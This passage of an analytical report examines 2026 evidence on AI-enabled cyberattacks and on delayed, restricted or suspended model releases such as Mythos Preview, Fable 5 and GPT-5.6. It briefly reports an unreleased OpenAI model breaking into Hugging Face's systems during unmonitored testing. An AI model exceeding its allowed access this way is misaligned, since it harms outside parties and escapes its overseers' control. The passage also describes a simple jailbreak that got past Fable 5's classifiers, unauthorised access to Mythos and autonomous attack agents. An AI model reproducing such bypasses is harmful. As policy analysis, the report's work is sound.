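Cyberattacks have the most data and the most confusing trends. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) summarises the American telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches. In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw. For the first time in the study's 19 years, software flaws were a more common way in than stolen passwords.

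The breaches happened too early to be explained by AI models' improved ability to find flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that they took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before attackers' use of AI to find flaws took off, and offers slow repair as the explanation. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes the slower repair to the growing number of flaws.

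AI may have had a smaller role. Verizon believes AI helps attackers exploit known flaws sooner, which makes slow repair more damaging. Verizon and Anthropic also studied how attackers use AI, and according to TechTarget, fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Verizon warned that its assessment might already be out of date, as CGTN (2026) reported in May.

Figures for 2026 point in both directions. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, collected them for Newsweek.

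| Measure | Period in 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Victims that criminals named on ransomware leak sites | January to September | up about 40% |
| Ransomware attacks counted by Forescout | January to June | up 25% |
| Attempted attacks per organisation each week | October | up 32% |
| Separate breaches counted by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | January to June | down about 10% |
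| Breach reports published by US authorities | January to June | down 16% |

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files or steal data, then demand payment. They name victims on leak sites, usually those who refuse to pay, so the count can rise without more attacks if more victims refuse. For refusals to explain the whole 40% rise, the share of victims refusing would have to go from, say, 50% to 70% in a year. Help Net Security reports that payments have been declining, but a change that large seems unlikely, so ransomware has probably increased. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks between July and September, more than in any earlier quarter.

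The falling series also has gaps. Stevenson notes that only 21 American states publish the breach reports they receive, and one breach can affect thousands of institutions. An attack on Canvas, a teaching platform with more than 8,000 client institutions, appears in only 15 filings. The attempted attacks include many unsuccessful automated scans. Together, these figures are evidence that ransomware increased during 2026, but they do not show whether breaches as a whole did.

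### The autumn of 2026

Many security firms saw a sudden jump in breaches in October 2026, which some of them call "Black October". BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches, and many put the rise at between 30% and 100%. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps hacking victims, turned away as many on 29 October as in the first six months of the year. Wiz, Google's cloud security firm, said requests to investigate suspected breaches had tripled.

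Requests for help can overstate the number of victims when firms are too busy to take every case. If 100 victims each call one firm, the firms receive 100 requests. If half of those victims are turned away and each call two more firms, the total rises to 200, though nobody else has been hacked. This could explain part of the jump at Wiz, but not why Sygnia ran out of staff in the first place.

Insurance data avoid most of this double counting. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in late October, compared with 48 in May, according to The Express Tribune's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* (2026). AI improved over the same period, but several other things could also have contributed to the increase.

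Better evidence comes from attacks in which investigators identified the tools. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had traced incidents to programs that let an AI model carry out an attack by itself. Security testers originally built these programs to probe their clients' defences. The NCSC names six and says the most prominent is currently Artex, which was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes a campaign in which AI agents attacked over 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 companies. Some of the breaches cost the attackers only about $50.

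Evidence from the attacks themselves ties part of the autumn rise to AI, but nobody has shown how large a part. The NCSC says these programs are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, so AI attacks may be over-represented among those that investigators can explain. Some of the attackers would also have broken in somewhere without AI, but more slowly. In October, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gave a much higher figure for AI's involvement, but attacks linked to AI in this way didn't necessarily depend on it.

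The rise also followed more than one release. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The weights of GLM-5.3 had come out by early September, which fits the timing, but companies released several other strong models over the summer. Defenders' use of AI added to the pressure too, because the flaws they discover create urgent work for security firms even before criminals exploit them. BNN Bloomberg reports that on 21 October European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on.

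The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses was new and that best practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw. This supports the view that AI mostly increases the number of attempts. An organisation with a forgotten password or an unprotected server could once hope that no attacker would look for it, but it can no longer rely on that when a program can search continuously with little effort.

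### How the four kinds of harm differ

| Harm | What followed release | What ties the change to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | A steep rise in AI videos, and a flood of edited photographs on X | The images themselves; Grok made every one in the CCDH's sample |
| Spam and email fraud | AI took over half of spam and a seventh of targeted fraud | A detector calibrated on emails from before ChatGPT; no evidence on losses |
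| Misleading images | AI images partly replaced other kinds in 2023 | Fact-checkers' findings; no evidence of more misinformation overall |
| Cyberattacks | More ransomware in 2026, and a sharp rise in incidents that autumn | Identified tools in some attacks, only timing for the rest |

The first row probably differs from the next two because different things limited offenders before. A convincing fake nude used to take skill and time, and making the image is most of the offence, so a tool that made it effortless led directly to more victims. Spam and false captions already took almost no effort to produce. Filters and readers' disbelief limited the people who sent them, and making text easier to write does little to overcome either.

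Nearly every step of a cyberattack used to require skilled labour, which limited the number of attacks. Help with one step saved some time, but the attacker still had to do the rest. Once an AI agent can carry out most of the steps, as in the campaign against 1,200 websites, the number of attacks can grow much faster. That would explain why Verizon's data up to 2025 show little effect from AI while the autumn of 2026 looks so different, although a few months of data aren't enough to be sure.

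Only the Grok case can be traced to one company's commercial product. The altered models on the abuse forum run on their users' own computers, and nobody knows which models the spammers used. In the NCSC's account of the autumn attacks, attackers got access to commercial models mainly through illegal resellers, so some of the misuse these models add comes from people the developers never agreed to serve.

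## Releases that were delayed, restricted or withdrawn

Releases that were held back also provide evidence about timing. OpenAI delayed its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 Anthropic restricted one model and then withdrew two others because of a government order, and OpenAI limited the launch of its next model. Whether these measures prevented misuse depends on what attackers went without, what defenders did with the time, and what would have happened anyway. The measures also had drawbacks, some of them for defenders.

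### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared a flood of machine-written fake news and reviews. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI first withheld the full model, then adopted the phrase "staged release" in May. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that releasing GPT-2 in stages gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as model size increased.

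The table below lists the steps. Parameters are a model's weights, and having more of them generally makes a model better. The scores measure how credible people found each version's text in a Cornell University survey, which OpenAI reported at the final release.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
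| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model. This was sensible reasoning about marginal risk, but it also means that propagandists already had most of what GPT-2 could offer them by August, so the effective delay was about six months.

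OpenAI and its research partners used the delay to study the danger. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in August that a practical detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written, and a detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 9,500 of them but wrongly flag 49,500 human posts. Defenders therefore learned during the delay that detection was hard, but they didn't gain much protection.

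OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2's use for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse". It acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat, and it couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies. Later events still support its finding. WormGPT appeared only in 2023, and the rise in AI-written spam that Barracuda measured began after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI correctly predicted some misuses of text generators, but it was several years early, so delaying GPT-2's release probably prevented little harm.

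The delay also depended on other groups choosing not to release similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large. OpenAI knew of no public release of a full-size model at that point. Several organisations followed OpenAI's example, including the start-up Hugging Face, which decided not to release the large GPT-2, and GROVER's developers, who kept the largest versions of their similar system private. The Brown University students then published their copy, which was enough to end the restriction.

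Delaying GPT-2 cost OpenAI no sales, because it gave the model away. Developers in 2026 would have lost much more revenue by waiting, and their models could do much more damage.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* gives examples from the announcement. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. It had also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

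Through Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Apple and the security firm CrowdStrike. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), but Schneier called it "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. They could both be right, since a company can attract customers by describing its product as dangerous even when the description is true.

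Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were that severe. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The security company Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into its latest release.

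The Firefox case is the best evidence that the restriction helped. Mythos had shown that it could attack Firefox, and browsers install updates easily. An attacker who got an equally good model that summer would have had 271 fewer flaws to find in an up-to-date copy. But some of those flaws might have been useless in a real attack, and Mozilla might have found some of the rest with public models.

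### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, was a harder case. Volunteers maintain much of it, and Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 projects for them.

By 22 May the model had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious (high or critical). Experts, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). It had yet to report another 827.

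Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had too much to do. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, which would make repair look faster than it was.

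The next table covers the programme over a longer period and counts flaws of every severity, so its figures can't be compared with the 75 out of 530. The May figures come from The Decoder and the November figures from the Anthropic (2026) dashboard, which also includes flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
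| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6%, but the number still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged also fell, from 91% to 71%, which suggests that they were falling behind.

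The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and maintainers may have judged others not worth fixing. But a patch protects only the people who install it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier complained that "almost none" of the dangerous flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His complaint about patching was fair. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details in May, because publishing unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. Schneier's claim about other models is harder to accept. Mozilla's results and AISI's tests suggest that Mythos Preview was a real advance, although AISI tested whole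 attacks, which involve more than finding flaws. Anthropic did acknowledge, however, that public models could already find many flaws.

Anthropic later made some outside checking possible by publishing a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that anyone can confirm afterwards that the company hasn't changed the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger for the security company VulnCheck about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings as serious, while maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3% of the same findings.

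Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings it checked were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains this, because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. The rate could therefore be accurate even if many reports were of little use. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos and confirmed one vulnerability.

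Garrity also found that people had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. If others could find these flaws independently, some attackers probably could too, so delaying reports until experts had checked them was also risky.

Companies patched vulnerabilities much faster when they were repairing their own code. In three weeks, customers of the new product Claude Security patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic doesn't report how severe these were, so many may have been minor. Still, the comparison suggests that many defenders needed staff and control over their own code more than they needed a restricted model.

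### How long attackers went without

Defenders had a head start of about three months. On 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public with safeguards, having judged it competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model that Anthropic considered comparable, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic had forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, but the first of them arrived at least a month before that period began.

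If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals could have used it against software that Mozilla and the other partners had not yet repaired, but it is much less clear how many would have. Britain's NCSC found that the attackers of autumn 2026 relied on weaknesses that were already well known. Perhaps Project Glasswing had removed the best new flaws by then, or perhaps attackers didn't need new flaws because so many organisations had left old ones open. If the second explanation is right, the restriction guarded against a kind of attack that was not yet common. It may still have been worthwhile, since one new flaw in a browser could expose hundreds of millions of people.

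The restriction mainly disadvantaged defenders outside the programme, who could not scan their own software with the best model. Most of them had no say in who was chosen. Glasswing's first partners included few companies in power, water or healthcare.

### Who counts as trusted

Restricting a model is useful only if the restriction keeps unauthorised users out. A small group that met on the chat service Discord told Bloomberg that it had gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access about two weeks later but had not used the model for cyberattacks.

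Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the unauthorised users had access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency.

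If Bloomberg's account is right, the incident did little harm because the intruders meant no harm. They were curious amateurs who got in by guessing, so a foreign intelligence service might have got in too. But they did not get the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including many in industries it had initially left out. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards, and Anthropic plans to offer Mythos-level abilities through the program for specific defensive tasks. OpenAI's trusted access tiers serve a similar purpose. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools eventually.

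Each organisation added to a programme makes a leak more likely. If each member had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200, and over 99% with 5,000. A programme that reaches most of the people who need it will probably leak, so its operator has to plan how to find and close stolen accounts quickly. A small programme is easier to guard, but it leaves out the hospitals and small banks that are least able to protect themselves.

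### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its full text. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create two things:

- a classified set of tests to decide which models have such advanced cyber abilities that they count as "covered frontier models", with the director of the National Security Agency making the decision
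- a voluntary arrangement through which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners

The government and the developer would also choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

The length of the government's access had been disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. Because the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, the public could wait much longer than that. During the 30 days, only the government can use the model. It can test the safeguards and protect its own systems, but a browser maker gets no early access until the model is released to trusted partners.

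Another part of the order may do more to reduce the backlog of unpatched flaws. It directed officials to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to confirm flaws, decide which matter most and coordinate patches. It also directed CISA to help get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are among the defenders that a small trusted access programme leaves out.

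An American developer may have good reasons to cooperate with the order, but the government can't use a voluntary arrangement to stop a Chinese company from publishing open weights.

### Fable 5 goes on sale and comes off

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber abilities. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, the public version of the restricted Mythos 5. Work on the safeguards must already have been well advanced on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. Testers from the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

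Fable's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should unlock only those requests. As a result, programmers and security staff get more refusals.

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

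Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors would jailbreak the models. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official focused instead on Anthropic, blaming its response to problems with the release. According to Bove, Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

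Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that new releases would practically stop if governments applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process.

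Anthropic later tested this argument. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model the company tried could also write the demonstration attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

This marginal-risk argument is strong for the tasks in the report. But easy tasks can't show how much of a model's ability a jailbreak exposes. The technique would be much more serious if it also worked on flaws that only Mythos could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have mostly had to rely on Anthropic's account. A fair test would apply the technique to a set of very hard tasks and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 without safeguards.

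The government's point about uncertainty was reasonable, because it had to decide within days and a single success by testers might have been the first sign of a larger weakness. Its remedy is harder to defend, because a ban on foreign nationals would have left American criminals with access if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written.

### What the suspension achieved

Attackers went without Fable for 19 days. They probably lost little, because they still had Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 and the open models, which could do everything described in Amazon's report. Anthropic's later record contains no cases of people misusing Fable or the Mythos models for attacks, but it is uncertain why.

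Some defenders lost more, because the suspension also cut off Glasswing partners who had been using Mythos 5. Bove reports that the government let over 100 American companies and agencies use it again in late June, and foreign partners waited longer. The order did not affect other Anthropic models, so partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview.

Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older model that was one of those that found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. Unless Opus 4.8's separate safeguards stop the request, the user gets much the same answer. So the new classifier may have done more to satisfy the government than to hinder attackers, at least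 for this technique.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic made several security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may matter more than the classifier, because they apply to later and more capable models. The government might have obtained them without a suspension, but Anthropic would have had less reason to agree quickly.

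Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and published an early version after Fable's return. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, since asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. The scale would give the companies and the government shared criteria, though they could still disagree about how to combine the scores.

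Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the suspension the same day. It could suspend the models only because it hosted them.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced three versions of GPT-5.6 and limited all of them to about 20 companies at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol, the most powerful version, as better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell below the "critical" level in its safety policy, but admitted that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

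OpenAI had said in early June that it would comply with the executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). It had shown the government the model for about a month before the launch. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected such severe limits, with officials approving each customer. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

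In June, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. This was legally true, but the government had just forced a competitor's model off the market, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad, but it accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release.

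That release came on 9 July, after the public had waited 13 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Before the preview began, OpenAI had already used over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. During the preview it planned to keep testing the safeguards and to learn how often they blocked legitimate work. The preview with 20 companies probably taught it more about those blocks than about determined attackers, because approved companies have little reason to attempt misuse.

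It is unclear whether the wait made GPT-5.6 any harder to misuse. Thirteen days is about Anthropic's average time for patching a serious flaw, so defenders with access could have repaired only a little of their software. Without the government's request, OpenAI would probably have offered the same model with much the same safeguards two weeks earlier. The delay also did little harm. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) describes OpenAI as ready to launch as soon as the government's concerns allowed.

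The rules for later models remain unclear. In August, an official said the voluntary framework for testing AI models was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the White House had not published it. The framework was still not public in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system. Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, since a published test could show attackers what to aim for, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a particular model was released too early.

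### Why no case is a clean experiment

| Case | Who went without | For how long | What attackers could use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Everyone except research partners | 9 months for the full model | Smaller versions |
| Mythos Preview | Everyone except Glasswing partners | 9 weeks until Fable, 3 months until GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 and older Claude models |
| Fable 5 | Everyone | 19 days | The same, and open models |
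| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 companies | 13 days | The same, and Fable from 1 July |

In these cases, other things changed along with the release date. Mythos Preview went to a few organisations in April, and Fable went to everyone in June with much stronger safeguards. If people misused Fable very little, the reason might be the safeguards, the two months of repairs, or both.

Developers and governments also delay the models that worry them most. A comparison of ten delayed models with ten that went on sale immediately might therefore find more misuse of the delayed ones even if the delays had worked, because those models were more dangerous to begin with.

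The recent delays were too short for any effect to show up in counts of harm. If, for example, criminals carried out 100 AI-assisted attacks a month and 5% of them depended on Fable, a 19-day suspension would prevent about three of the 63 attacks expected in that time. The total would commonly vary by eight in either direction by chance, so nobody could detect the effect. The GPT-2 delay was long enough, but OpenAI had no reliable count of misuse.

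Anthropic's experts can't check every possible flaw at once, so some projects have to wait. Anthropic could use this backlog to measure how much harm a few weeks of earlier warning prevents, which is the benefit that developers and governments claim when they hold a model back. When several flaws look equally serious, it could choose at random which to report first, then record how many in each group attackers exploited before a patch came out. This would be no less fair than the present queue, as long as obvious emergencies still went first.

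## What company records show about competition and profit

Developers' safety policies, their conduct before launches and their staff's accounts are the most direct evidence of why they release when they do. If competition is the main cause of early release, a company should take more care when it is far ahead or when its rivals are careful too. If the externality is the main cause, a company should protect outsiders too little even when no rival is close. Companies have a reason to favour the first explanation because it shifts the blame to others, so what they gave up for safety is better evidence than their statements.

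### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

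The condition about overall risk relies on marginal-risk reasoning, and it is easier to meet than it sounds. In the earlier invented example, a model without safeguards added 30 successes among 1,000 attackers. Suppose a rival's equally capable product blocks half of the help it would otherwise give attackers, so it adds 15. If OpenAI then cut its own blocking rate from 95% to 60%, attackers who could use either product would gain nothing, because the rival's would still help them more. But if half of the attackers used only OpenAI's model, their added successes would rise from about 1 to 6. OpenAI itself would decide whether that increase was meaningful. The clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others, since they need only stay somewhat stricter than that developer.

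OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to a break-in and a finding about OpenAI's next model, Astra. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and OpenAI had found that Astra might reach the framework's "critical" level for cyberattacks. Neither cause was a rival's release. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

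OpenAI now requires the new monitoring for an important stage of training its most capable models. The monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power, so work that used to take ten months would take about twelve on the same computers. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. These measures slow down a company that has close rivals, but they mainly protect against a model's own misbehaviour and do less to stop customers misusing it.

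In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made a firmer promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

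Anthropic explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as a response to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its promise because of a race it expected. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an Anthropic employee's personal views, notes that even before the change, the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

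The current policy replaces the general promise with three that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
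| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, the case in which the race model predicts the least safety. There, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. One would expect this arrangement from a developer that worries about competition. A company that wanted to sell early regardless of its rivals would gain nothing from the first promise, which could cost it a lot of revenue. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead, so outsiders would have trouble proving that it had broken the promise.

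These promises also have little to do with most misuse. "Highly capable" refers to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model could be very useful to fraudsters and hackers without reaching that level.

For biological and chemical weapons, the policy depends on rivals in a different way. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. For models that could help a well-funded team invent new ones, it recommends that the whole industry adopt protections that even such a team would be unlikely to defeat by jailbreak or theft. Its own, weaker plan is to apply protections at least as strong as today's to more kinds of use, and to propose policies for detecting and responding to such threats. Competition has therefore left a gap in protection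 against the most capable attackers, at least by Anthropic's own account.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without restoring the general promise. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Another revision that month let the trust that helps govern the company request outside reviews of its risk reports. Outside reviewers make risks harder to hide, but they can't stop a release.

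### Reports of shortened testing

Google and Microsoft made the first hurried launches of the chatbot era in early 2023, after ChatGPT's sudden success. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft presented its new Bing chatbot the next day. Within days, users had provoked Bing into making threats and declaring its love for a journalist. In April, Bloomberg reported that one Google employee who tested Bard before its launch had called it "a pathological liar", and that others had warned about dangerous advice. Google replied that it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles.

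These launches help to separate the two motives. Google had built a conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021 but had offered it to the public only in limited tests. Google sought profit both before and after ChatGPT appeared, so the profit motive alone can't explain why it suddenly hurried, but the arrival of a rival can. However, the rival mattered partly because it threatened Google's income from search, so this was competition for profit, and a non-profit in Google's position might have felt less pressure. ChatGPT had also shown that people wanted such a product. The worst reported faults were wrong or strange answers, which are little evidence of how carefully either company had guarded against misuse.

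The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed tests for dangerous abilities in its model GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It had launched GPT-4o on 13 May, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests rivalry, although it could be a coincidence.

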